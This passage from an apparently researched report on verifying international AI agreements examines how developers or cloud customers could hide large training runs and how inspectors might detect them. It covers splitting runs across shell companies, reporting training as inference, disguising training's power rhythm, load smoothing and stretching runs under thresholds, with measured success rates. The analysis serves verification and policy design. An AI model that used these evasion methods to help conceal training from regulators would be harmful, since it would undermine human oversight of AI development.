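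Microsoft has a bigger gap. The data centres it owns use about 43% of its electricity, according to S&P Global (2026), which leaves about 21 TWh outside the list of locations. The accountants who reviewed Microsoft's total did not review that list either.

A run also adds much less to a site's total electricity use if it replaces other work. If 290,000 chips were already busy answering requests, moving them to training would change the site's annual use only slightly.

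### How do AI companies divide their computing?

Published estimates of how AI work is normally divided between training and other uses differ too much for a verifier to calculate how much training a company should be doing and look for an excess. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each accounted for about a third of AI's power demand. Tanner and colleagues write that, by some estimates, inference makes up as much as 80% to 90% of AI computing.

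Epoch's estimate is more useful here because it separates experiments from large training runs. The higher figure is the upper end of a range, and Tanner and colleagues don't explain the method behind it. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between companies, since a company that rents out finished models needs far more inference than a laboratory preparing its next one. The split between training and inference can also change within months, as a developer finishes a run and moves its chips to serving customers.

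In a fleet with 2,000 MW of AI computing, inference would use about 670 MW under Epoch's split, and at least 1,600 MW if its share were 80% or more. The difference between those two figures is 930 MW, more than twice the load of the reference run. A company could therefore describe a hidden run as inference, and its claimed inference load would still be well within the published range. It could also describe the run as experiments, because developers run many of them, some on thousands of chips, and outsiders have no list to check the claim against.

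Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because most of its computation goes into generating attempts at problems, and chips do the same computation when they answer customers. If generation took 80% of the power in a 380 MW reinforcement learning run (an assumed share), about 304 MW would technically be inference and only 76 MW would go to adjusting the model. A company could then report most of the training run as inference without inventing any of the work.

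A customer's answer leaves the data centre, while an attempt generated for training goes to a program that scores it and then to the chips that train the model. The chips generating the attempts also receive new versions of the model, perhaps many times a day, whereas a commercial service may keep the same version for weeks. A verifier could see both differences in network and software records, but not in an electricity bill.

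### What if a customer is hiding from the cloud company?

A customer who rents chips has to deceive a company that runs the machines and sends the bills. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper from the AAAI conference on AI, examine how a customer might try. "Compute structuring" means dividing or disguising work to avoid a rule based on computation. They describe three forms:

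- **Sequential work.** The customer trains in stages on different accounts or with different providers, and passes the half-trained model from one to the next.
- **Parallel work.** Several accounts train at the same time as parts of one run, exchanging updates as they go.
- **Masking.** The customer makes training look like something else, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that it resembles inference, or by imitating a weather simulation.

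Seferis and Fist consider sequential work the easiest and cheapest, because the training itself hardly changes. Providers already hold a good deal of evidence about all three:

| Record | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved, and for how long | Yes | The most computation the job could have done |
| Traffic between servers and with the outside | Yes | Whether machines are working together |
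| Energy use | Yes | Whether the machines are busy |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some do | What kind of job it might be |
| Customer's name, billing address, payment card and internet addresses | Yes | Who is behind the account |
| Code, training data and settings | No, to protect privacy | What the job is |

Their detection method has two steps. The first sorts individual jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. It classes a job as training if the job exceeds the limits on all three measures or the customer declares it as training, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, so that the provider notices the pieces of a divided run.

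In the second step, a program takes all of a customer's suspicious jobs and totals those that ran one after another, those that ran side by side and exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of the two. If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model in less than three or four years, the customer gets an inspection.

Masking does little against this method because a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs, so the job still exceeds the limit. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that a customer could get around the check on parallel work by using a training method that exchanges almost no data. They considered this unproven because the experiments they cite used models of up to 1 billion parameters. Such training has since reached 72.7 billion parameters, so this weakness is more serious than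 the paper suggests.

### Would the detection method work?

Seferis and Fist make a reasoned case but did not test the method on real jobs. They say the public records of cloud workloads don't resemble the training of leading models.

False alarms could be a serious problem. The first limit applies to the operations that chips could perform at full speed, so about 120 H100s rented for 100 days would exceed 10^24 even if they were never used for training. The speed limit is also low. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs only about 2,600 H100s, and a customer who rented that many for one afternoon could trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford to train a leading model. But many more companies rent a few thousand chips, and an inspector would have to work out which were training.

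A developer could also hide a training run by splitting it among several shell companies. The program adds up each customer's jobs separately, and the companies would look like different customers. Seferis and Fist rely on providers to check identities and to share reports with each other or with a regulator. They say such reporting exists only in part, and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate.

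Shell companies would still do little to hide a run as large as the reference run. To keep every piece below 10^26 FLOP, the customer would need at least 11 accounts, each renting 290,000 H100s for about nine days, and the provider would see the same block of machines pass from one unknown company to the next. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be easier to hide under a rule with a threshold of 10^24. Its 11 accounts could each rent about 2,900 H100s for about nine days, which would look much more like ordinary business. Splitting a run among shell companies therefore mainly threatens the low thresholds in the strictest draft treaties.

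### What if the cloud company is hiding its own run?

A cloud company that does the training itself controls the records that would expose a dishonest customer. It can label the job as inference, leave it out of its reports and decide who may see the logs. A company might also protect a valued customer. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers running their most demanding AI work on its machines, and any provider would hesitate to report a customer that large.

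Hiding a run in a cloud company's total load costs little extra, because an openly declared run would use the same chips and give up the same rental income. For the reference run, that is 696 million chip-hours, worth about $1.4 billion at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The company also avoids the efficiency it would lose by spreading the run over many small sites.

The displaced customers matter more as evidence, because salespeople would have to turn away or delay business and a large block of chips would earn nothing for 100 days. A fast-growing company could avoid some of this by using new machines before customers start using them. Amazon added more than 1.2 GW of data-centre capacity in the last quarter of 2025, over three times the load of the reference run.

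Staff are a greater risk to the operator. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run on 290,000 H100s would have about 137 unexpected interruptions a day. Technicians could replace the faulty parts without knowing what the job was, but the engineers who restarted the run would know, and so would the researchers and the managers who assigned them so many chips.

Insiders have exposed Amazon's internal records before. SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* draws on leaked data showing leasing arrangements with 180 partners. It also draws on a former employee's letter warning the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, that undisclosed sites could conceal a monopoly. The regulator did not open a monopoly investigation, so a leak doesn't guarantee action.

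### Which records would settle the question?

The most direct evidence is the log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. It records which account used which machines and for how long, so a job that held 290,000 chips for 100 days would be obvious. A company could falsify the log, but inspectors could check it against an inventory of the chips and the customers' bills:

chip-hours available = hours billed to customers + declared internal hours + idle and repair hours

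A company with 2 million H100-equivalents has 4.8 billion chip-hours in 100 days. The reference run would use 14.5% of them, far too much to pass as a rounding error. Electricity data would be very useful here. It couldn't identify the job, but it would contradict a claim that those chips were idle, because idle chips draw much less power.

A more careful company would describe the missing hours as inference. Inspectors could then ask for logs of the requests, which should exist even for users who pay nothing. The company would be hardest to disprove if it said its own staff had used the chips to run finished models, because that work produces no customer bills and little outside traffic.

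Storage records could test that claim, because training changes a model and inference does not. With so many interruptions a day, a large run has to save copies of the changing model often to avoid losing too much work at each restart. A series of these copies, matched to the scheduler's log, would be close to proof of training. The company could delete the copies, but it would also have to alter the storage and network logs consistently, which would involve more staff.

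A government can order a company on its own territory to hand over all these records. A foreign verifier would need an agreement that let inspectors read the logs and count the chips themselves, because the company and its government could otherwise falsify the records together.

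## Can training be made to look like inference at a metered site?

A power meter that inspectors own and have sealed would be much harder to falsify than a company's logs, but it helps only if training still looks different from inference when the operator knows it is being watched. Rearranging a run to hide it from the meter is expensive, but smoothing out its power use is much cheaper, and many operators already have good reason to do so.

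### Why does training have a rhythm?

The power of a synchronised run rises and falls once a second as the run alternates between computing and exchanging results. Each cycle is one iteration, and this rhythm is the run's iteration cadence. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the computing phase at 55% to 80% of each cycle and the drop in power at about 30%. For the reference run, that would be a drop of more than 100 MW. The drop can be much deeper. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a job on 50,000 chips that might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW.

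Servers running inference don't share a rhythm. An inference system adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the work in each step keeps changing. The servers also have no reason to wait for each other, whereas training chips have to share their gradients, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes.

If the power draw of 10,000 machines in a building rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one machine. If the machines fluctuate independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total swing is only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) that of one machine.

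### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real facility, so they simulated one with Ko and Zhu's model of training. One large job uses 90% of the AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either training or inference, and a program has to tell which from five minutes of readings.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every iteration waits for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of the simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a tone as its pitch changes:

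1. The program cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies around one cycle per second, compared with the typical strength in that frame.
3. It picks one frequency per frame to form a path, and looks for the path with the best score.
4. It reports training if that score is above a threshold that only 1% of the inference traces exceed.

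The score rewards strong frequencies and penalises jumps between them:

score = average strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency

There are about 10^49 possible paths, but a standard technique called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. In the simulation, inference fluctuates more than training overall, but its fluctuations are spread over many frequencies, so no smooth path gets a high score.

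The program detected every run with little or moderate drift and 96% of runs with the most drift tested, at a 1% false-alarm rate. This requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second lowered detection just as much, because the rise and fall within each cycle cancel out. The minimum of two readings assumes a simple meter; one that filters out fast changes would need about 3.4 readings a second.

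These requirements are modest, but existing meters often don't meet them. A single 15-minute utility reading covers about 900 iterations. Even Meta's system reads its critical electrical equipment at most once every three seconds, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). Inspectors would probably have to install their own meters.

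### How well did disguises work?

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises, assuming that the operator knew how the detector worked but couldn't tamper with the meter. The disguises disturb the timing of iterations, shift the rhythm to another frequency, change the shape of the rise and fall in power draw, or mix the run with other work.

The program still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 versions tested. Adding idle time hid at most 24% of five-minute windows, and the version that hid that many made the run take about 2.6 times as long. Only varying the amount of work in each iteration seriously weakened detection. The strongest form of this hid 73% of windows without slowing the chips.

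But the operator has to stay hidden for the whole run, and each day contains 288 five-minute windows. If each window were judged alone, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, too many for inspectors to act on. The program therefore combines evidence across windows by giving each one a multiplier. A window with a score that only 1% of inference traces reach gets a multiplier of 5, while a typical inference window gets about 0.7. The program multiplies these together and raises an alarm when the running product passes 1,000. At an honest site, the chance of a false alarm is then at most about one in a thousand, however long the run, provided the windows are independent and the site resembles the model.

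This test detected 44% of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would probably catch few of the others, because 25 of the 26 simulated runs that went undetected for a day looked so much like inference that the evidence against them was not growing on average. A 100-day run with this disguise might therefore have about a one-in-eight chance of avoiding detection by this test.

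### Why does this disguise waste computation?

Varying the work keeps the chips busy but makes their work less useful. Each iteration updates the model using one batch of data. A larger batch gives a more accurate update, but with diminishing returns:

progress per update = batch size ÷ (batch size + noise scale)

The noise scale measures how much the best update differs from one piece of data to the next. In Kimpson and colleagues' experiment, it was about 14 units of data. At that scale, two updates on 8 units each would make 0.73 units of progress in total, compared with 0.68 for an uneven pair on 4 and 12 units, and 0.53 for a single update on all 16. An operator who varies the amount of data per update therefore makes less progress, because more of the computation goes into large updates, where it achieves less.

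To measure the loss, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on a single Nvidia A100, an older chip. With the strongest disguise, the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after they retuned the training settings. Another form of the disguise hid only 55% of windows and needed 267% more computation.

If the 93% figure held for the reference run, the load would rise from 380 MW to about 730 MW, or the run would take 193 days instead of 100. But DeepSeek-V3 has over 20,000 times as many parameters as the test model, and nobody has measured the penalty at that scale. The formula also predicted a penalty of 163% in the case where the measured penalty was 267%. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of disguise takes much more power or time, but weak evidence of how much more a leading model would need.

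### What can probes on individual chips detect?

A meter at the building's input measures the combined power of thousands of chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity for five seconds at a time. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step limited by memory speed.

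They then disguised training in four ways. The hardest to detect hid small updates among long stretches of inference. A program trained only on ordinary recordings caught 30% to 74% of these cases, depending on the AI model. Training it on the other three disguises raised that to 48% to 88%, and adding a rule that detects the dip raised it to at least 98%. The program caught at least 99% of the other disguises once it was trained on similar ones.

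The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. The disguise that was hardest to detect is less useful for training a large model from scratch, because it adjusts only a small fraction of the parameters.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors already inside the chips, which report nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip. They then went through five rounds of inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the program to catch them. The original program never detected some of the early disguises. After retraining, its accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises it had not been trained on, but it caught only 43% to 87% of those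 designed with knowledge of its inner workings.

Disguised runs that used several chips at once were much easier to catch, with detection rates of 99.6% or better. This is encouraging for a verifier looking for large runs, but the tests used at most eight chips. An operator who controls the software could also replace the sensor readings with false ones, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't yet exist.

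A third approach is to check a chip's activity against the work the operator has declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current while it was idle or running inference, and trained a program to flag anything else. Without any examples of training to learn from, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including those with five kinds of disguise. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

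The program can fail if the recording of honest work is incomplete or includes secret training. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the program may raise constant false alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the program can end up classifying training as honest work and raise no alarm. Inspectors would need to control what runs while they record, and test the program afterwards with known examples of training.

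| Study | Source of readings | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% of runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |
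| Kimpson | Probe on one chip's power cables | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | At least 99.9%, if the recordings are honest |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because accuracy also counts false alarms and the studies tested different disguises. Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of legitimate work on one chip. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 a day, although inspectors could ignore alarms that didn't occur on many chips at the same time.

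Inspectors could put probes on a random sample of chips instead of on every chip. In a fleet of 2 million H100-equivalents, the reference run would occupy 14.5% of the chips, so a sample of 30 would have a 99% chance of including at least one from the run. But an operator who knew which chips had probes could train on the others, so inspectors would have to move the probes without notice or use meters that cover the whole site.

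### Could inspectors use total energy instead?

Company-wide energy totals reveal very little about training, and even a single site's total is a weak check. The problem, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), is that the energy needed for an operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and other choices the operator controls. On an A100, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

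An operator could run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on hidden work. The limit on what could be hidden this way is:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of declared work + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the chips' spare time. In the worst case, metering couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to exploit this weakness could still hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity.

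If inspectors could re-run the declared work and observe how the chips were operating, the limit would fall to 5.9%. That would be a great improvement, but if the same percentage applied to the reference run's 290,000 H100s, an operator could still hide about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, which is more than California's threshold. So an energy total is most useful alongside a test for the rhythm of training.

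### Which honest loads look like training?

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that followed a regular schedule but involved no training, including a power controller that switched on and off and a program that sent inference requests in bursts. Three classifiers flagged all five as training in at least 97% of cases. The power management of a real A100 also produces a slow rhythm when its load varies.

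Large inference jobs may become harder to distinguish from training over time. In *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) expect inference to rely more on large groups of connected machines, which would make its power use more like that of training. Processing a large set of documents overnight can also produce repeated, synchronised steps. Inspectors could keep a list of the known rhythms in each site's power use, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training match one of them. An alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to inspect the logs than as proof of a violation.

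Conversely, training can lack the expected rhythm. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of H100 jobs with cycles lasting from one second to tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues' program searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss some runs that nobody had tried to hide. Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run has steps of about five seconds, which is also outside that range. Inspectors could use longer frames to search for slower rhythms.

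Low-communication training is harder to detect. If groups of chips work independently for hundreds of steps, each group's power draw may follow its own rhythm, and these rhythms partly cancel at the facility meter. The simulated detector still worked when the main run used only a fifth of the site's AI power, so dividing a run into a few groups might not be enough to hide it. Many small groups would be harder to detect, but they would also make training less efficient. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from inference, because most of its computation is inference.

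### Smoothing that protects the grid also hides the rhythm

Power companies dislike the same power swings that help a verifier detect training. According to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, large jobs can cause swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads, including AI training (NERC, 2026). In its alert, NERC called on grid planners to collect data on how quickly these loads change, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

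Those records could help a government verifier. But *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also describes a move towards grid-connection rules that limit the size of regular swings in power draw. Operators would then have to smooth their load, so a verifier could not treat smoothing as suspicious.

An operator can smooth power draw by giving chips dummy calculations while they wait for results. Meta tried this on a cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips at a 150 MW site. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the visible pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%. An operator hiding a training run would lose far less performance this way than by varying the work, which was measured to require 93% extra computation.

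Dummy work uses extra electricity. Filling a 30% dip that lasts a third of each cycle would raise average power by about 11%. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that dummy workloads could cost tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt-scale site. That is small compared with the cost of running such a site.

Meta's smoothing is less certain to defeat a meter built to detect training. If Meta checked the result with its ordinary monitoring system, the readings would have been too infrequent to show a once-a-second rhythm. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, filling in the dips did not hide any runs from the tracker. Measuring a smoothed cluster with a fast meter would settle the question and would be one of the most useful experiments to do next.

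Energy storage avoids the need for dummy work. It charges when the chips use less power and discharges when they use more, so the meter records a nearly steady load and the run loses no speed. For the reference run, smoothing a 30% dip would require moving only about 8 kilowatt-hours per cycle, roughly a tenth of what an electric car's battery holds. An 80% dip would need about three times as much. But the equipment must handle tens of megawatts and would go through more than 8 million cycles in 100 days. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that supercapacitors suit such rapid cycling better than batteries because they wear out much more slowly.

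Smoothing the load well is still difficult with large batteries, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes high-performance control of them as an open problem. Partial smoothing may not hide much. In the simulation, equipment that removed half of the fluctuation near the training rhythm had almost no effect on detection. Removing 90% to 100% of the fluctuation at the worst frequencies still left 45% to 63% of runs detectable.

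### Where should the meter go?

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they propose a way to respond to it. Inspectors could put a meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still rises and falls, or measure the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. Both would work well if the storage is a large battery outside the building or at the end of a row of racks.

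Newer equipment makes this harder by putting the storage inside the racks. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes capacitors in the rack's power supply that charge and discharge as the chips' demand changes. A meter at the building's input, or even on the cable into the rack, would measure only the smoothed load. Inspectors would need access to the wiring inside the rack to measure the chips' actual demand.

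Meta's cluster had 36 chips in each computing rack, so measuring every rack in a similar cluster would take about 2,300 power meters. Inspectors could measure a random sample instead, because the racks in a synchronised run draw power in the same rhythm, but they would again have to keep the operator from training only on unmeasured racks. A company may also object to equipment that could reveal commercially valuable details about its models.

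Dummy work would steady the power draw of the chips themselves, so moving the meter would not solve the problem. A very fast probe might still detect the parameter updates, but researchers would need to test that on chips running dummy work. If the probe failed, inspectors would have to look for the dummy work in the operator's software, and they would again need access to records that the operator controls.

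## Does running more slowly keep a run below a power threshold?

Inspectors can put meters only at sites they know about, so an operator may prefer a site that draws too little power to attract attention. The operator can reduce a run's power draw by using fewer chips for longer. This works well for runs of up to about 10^26 FLOP. The reference run is harder to hide this way, because on H100s drawing less than 10 MW it would take about ten years, and by then other developers would have far better models. An agreement that slowed AI progress for everyone would make a slow run more worthwhile.

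### Trading power for time

A run on a given type of chip needs about the same energy however long it takes, so a longer run draws less power on average. Stretching the reference run from 100 days to two years would cut its average power from 380 MW to 52 MW, which is still well above the roughly 10 MW at which public satellite searches start to miss sites.

| Run | Chips | Power over 100 days | Power over two years | Time needed at 10 MW |
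|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | H100 | 380 MW | 52 MW | 10.4 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | Late 2026, at 26% a year | 150 MW | 21 MW | 4.1 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | Late 2026, at 40% a year | 100 MW | 14 MW | 2.7 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 38 MW | 5 MW | 380 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Late 2026, at 40% a year | 10 MW | 1.4 MW | 100 days |

With the best current chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP hardly needs stretching at all.

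Stretching the run also saves money on hardware. The reference run needs 290,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, but only about 40,000 to finish in two years. Rahman's estimates imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, so the bill falls from $14.5 billion to $2 billion. An operator who rents chips saves nothing, because the run uses the same number of chip-hours either way.

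### The longest run worth doing

The main cost of a slow run is that chips and algorithms improve while it continues. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a developer should start training in order to have the best possible model by a fixed deadline. An early start leaves more time to train, while a late start allows the developer to buy better chips. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T performs:

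total computation = computing speed at time 0 × e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g. Waiting another month makes the chips slightly faster but leaves one month less for training, and the gain and loss cancel when the time left is 1/g. A run longer than that would have achieved more if it had started later.

Using 2022 trends, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a limit of 3.6 years when they considered only better chips. Including better algorithms reduced it to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well reduced it to 6.5 months. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer buys new chips during the run but keeps the original algorithm, which gave a limit of 10.2 months.

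Epoch AI later updated the calculation, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, and got a limit of about nine months, with a range of 6 to 14. Epoch left out growing budgets because it thinks developers can now add chips during a run. It also found that the length of the largest runs had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit around May 2027. In its forecast with EPRI, Epoch expected this growth to slow to 10–20% a year because developers want to try new ideas quickly.

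The inputs have since changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year. Progress in algorithms and training data is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The rates add in the formula:

longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ (ln(yearly chip gain) + ln(yearly software gain))

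| Yearly software gain | Longest worthwhile run, with chips improving 1.49-fold |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 11 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 4.4 months |
| 50-fold | 2.8 months |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to match an existing capability. Its rate of 60× per year would reduce the limit on run length to 2.7 months. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a two-year run looks like a poor choice.

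The formula assumes smooth progress, but chips improve in jumps. Epoch found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An operator who committed to a long run just before such a jump would lose much more than the formula predicts.

Developers also may not think this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the model with past runs. Most were shorter than the proposed limits, but the data did not support the model's account of how developers choose a run's length. A reply to the post suggests that developers mostly weigh an AI model's improvement during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later, but that a limit of about a year should still hold while progress stays this fast. That seems reasonable,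 and the formula is more useful for estimating when a long run stops making sense than for predicting what any company will do.

### When does a later start finish first?

If an operator had begun a GPT-4-scale run in December 2022 and stretched it over three years to keep the load below 1 MW, it would have finished in December 2025. By then, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) had estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. If that site could devote all its chips to one run, it would finish in about a day and a third.

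The same could happen to the reference run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days at 40% utilisation. A competitor with that capacity could start in the last month of a two-year run and still finish first. Competitors are still expanding. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch, and Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year.

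A state might not care about being first. It might want a model with a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, even if other countries already have better ones. But stretching can still be a mistake for such a state, because waiting also reduces the power it needs. If the site can't draw more than 10 MW, the time until the model is ready is:

time to finish = waiting time + time the run would take today ÷ (yearly chip gain × yearly software gain)^(waiting time in years)

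The operator finishes earliest by waiting to start until the run would take 1/g, where g now includes the improvement in chips' energy efficiency rather than in their price. The table applies this to a model as good as the one the reference run would produce today. Training it at 10 MW on the best chips of late 2026 would take 1,000 days if the operator started immediately.

| Rate of progress | Best waiting time | Length of run | Total |
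|---|---|---|---|
| Software 3-fold a year, chips 1.4-fold | 348 days | 254 days | 602 days |
| Software 10-fold a year, chips 1.4-fold | 274 days | 138 days | 412 days |
| Software 1.5-fold a year, chips 1.06-fold | 189 days | 787 days | 976 days |

In the first two cases, the operator gets the model more than a year sooner by waiting nine to twelve months before starting. The site also operates for a much shorter time, so there is less opportunity to find it.

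This assumes that the operator can get the newer chips and learn the better algorithms. Export controls or a chip registry might block access to the chips, but algorithms are harder to restrict. An operator with only H100s, but whose software improved threefold a year, would still finish in about three years instead of ten by waiting to start. Someone who needs the model urgently, or expects enforcement to get stricter soon, might start at once.

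### What if an agreement slows everyone down?

If an agreement slows progress, waiting saves only 24 days (last row of the table), so the operator may as well start immediately and train for almost three years.

Rahman uses the same formula, with growth in spending included, to get the two-year limit for runs spread over many small sites. Rahman assumes that under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chip performance per dollar would grow 6% a year, software efficiency 50% and spending 3%, which gives a limit of 740 days.

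Rahman chose these rates after corresponding with the treaty's authors. The treaty is meant to stop progress in algorithms and hardware, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. The spending figure is roughly the growth rate of the wider economy. These assumptions are reasonable but untested, and the result depends mainly on how fast software improves. The limit would fall to about 15 months if software improved twofold a year, and rise to more than three years if it improved only 25% a year.

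An agreement that effectively restrains everyone else therefore gives a cheat more time to finish a run. In 740 days, a 10 MW site could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, or 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP on the best chips of late 2026. Both are far above the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Running more slowly is much less useful for evading the treaty's registration rule, which covers groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. At that speed, they would need about 100 weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, just inside Rahman's two-year limit. At the 40% utilisation assumed for the reference run, they would need about five years. A single unregistered group could therefore barely break the ban within two years, if at all, but several groups working together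 could do so much sooner.

### Which rules does stretching defeat?

The answer depends on whether a rule limits how fast an operator computes or how much computation goes into a model. A power cap limits speed, and the speed it allows rises as chips become more efficient.

| Rule | Does stretching defeat it? | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on power at any moment | Yes | More efficient chips; storage that hides short peaks |
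| Cap on energy used in a year | Yes, if the run can last several years | More efficient chips; short, intense runs |
| Cap on FLOP per second | Yes | Splitting the chips between sites |
| Cap on total FLOP for a model | No | Better algorithms; hard to measure from outside |

An annual energy cap limits average power over the year. A cap of 88 GWh would permit 10 MW all year, so the reference run on H100s could comply by taking 10.4 years. It would also permit 380 MW for nine and a half days, which a 10 MW power cap would not. If the cap applied to calendar years, an operator could double the allowance by running across New Year. Under a limit of 500 GWh a year, the reference run could use 456 GWh before midnight on December 31 and the same amount afterwards, and finish in 100 days. Applying the cap to any 12 consecutive months would prevent this.

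Limits on speed can be useful if they are low enough. Koopmanschap and Barten list a licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second in the draft by Miotti and colleagues, and 10^18 in Aguirre's. If these refer to peak speed, they correspond to about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Both drafts also require a licence for runs from 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, chips just under the first draft's speed limit would take about eight years to reach that total, which makes stretching a run impractical. Under the second draft, it would take about 290 days, so stretching would still be practical.

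A cap on total FLOP applies to a slow run as much as a fast one, provided the count never restarts. Otherwise, an operator might train for a year, save the model, and call the next year's work a new run. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* closes this gap by counting all the earlier computation that went into a model, including what other AI models used to produce its training data. Dividing the work among accounts would not change the legal total, though it could make the total harder to work out.

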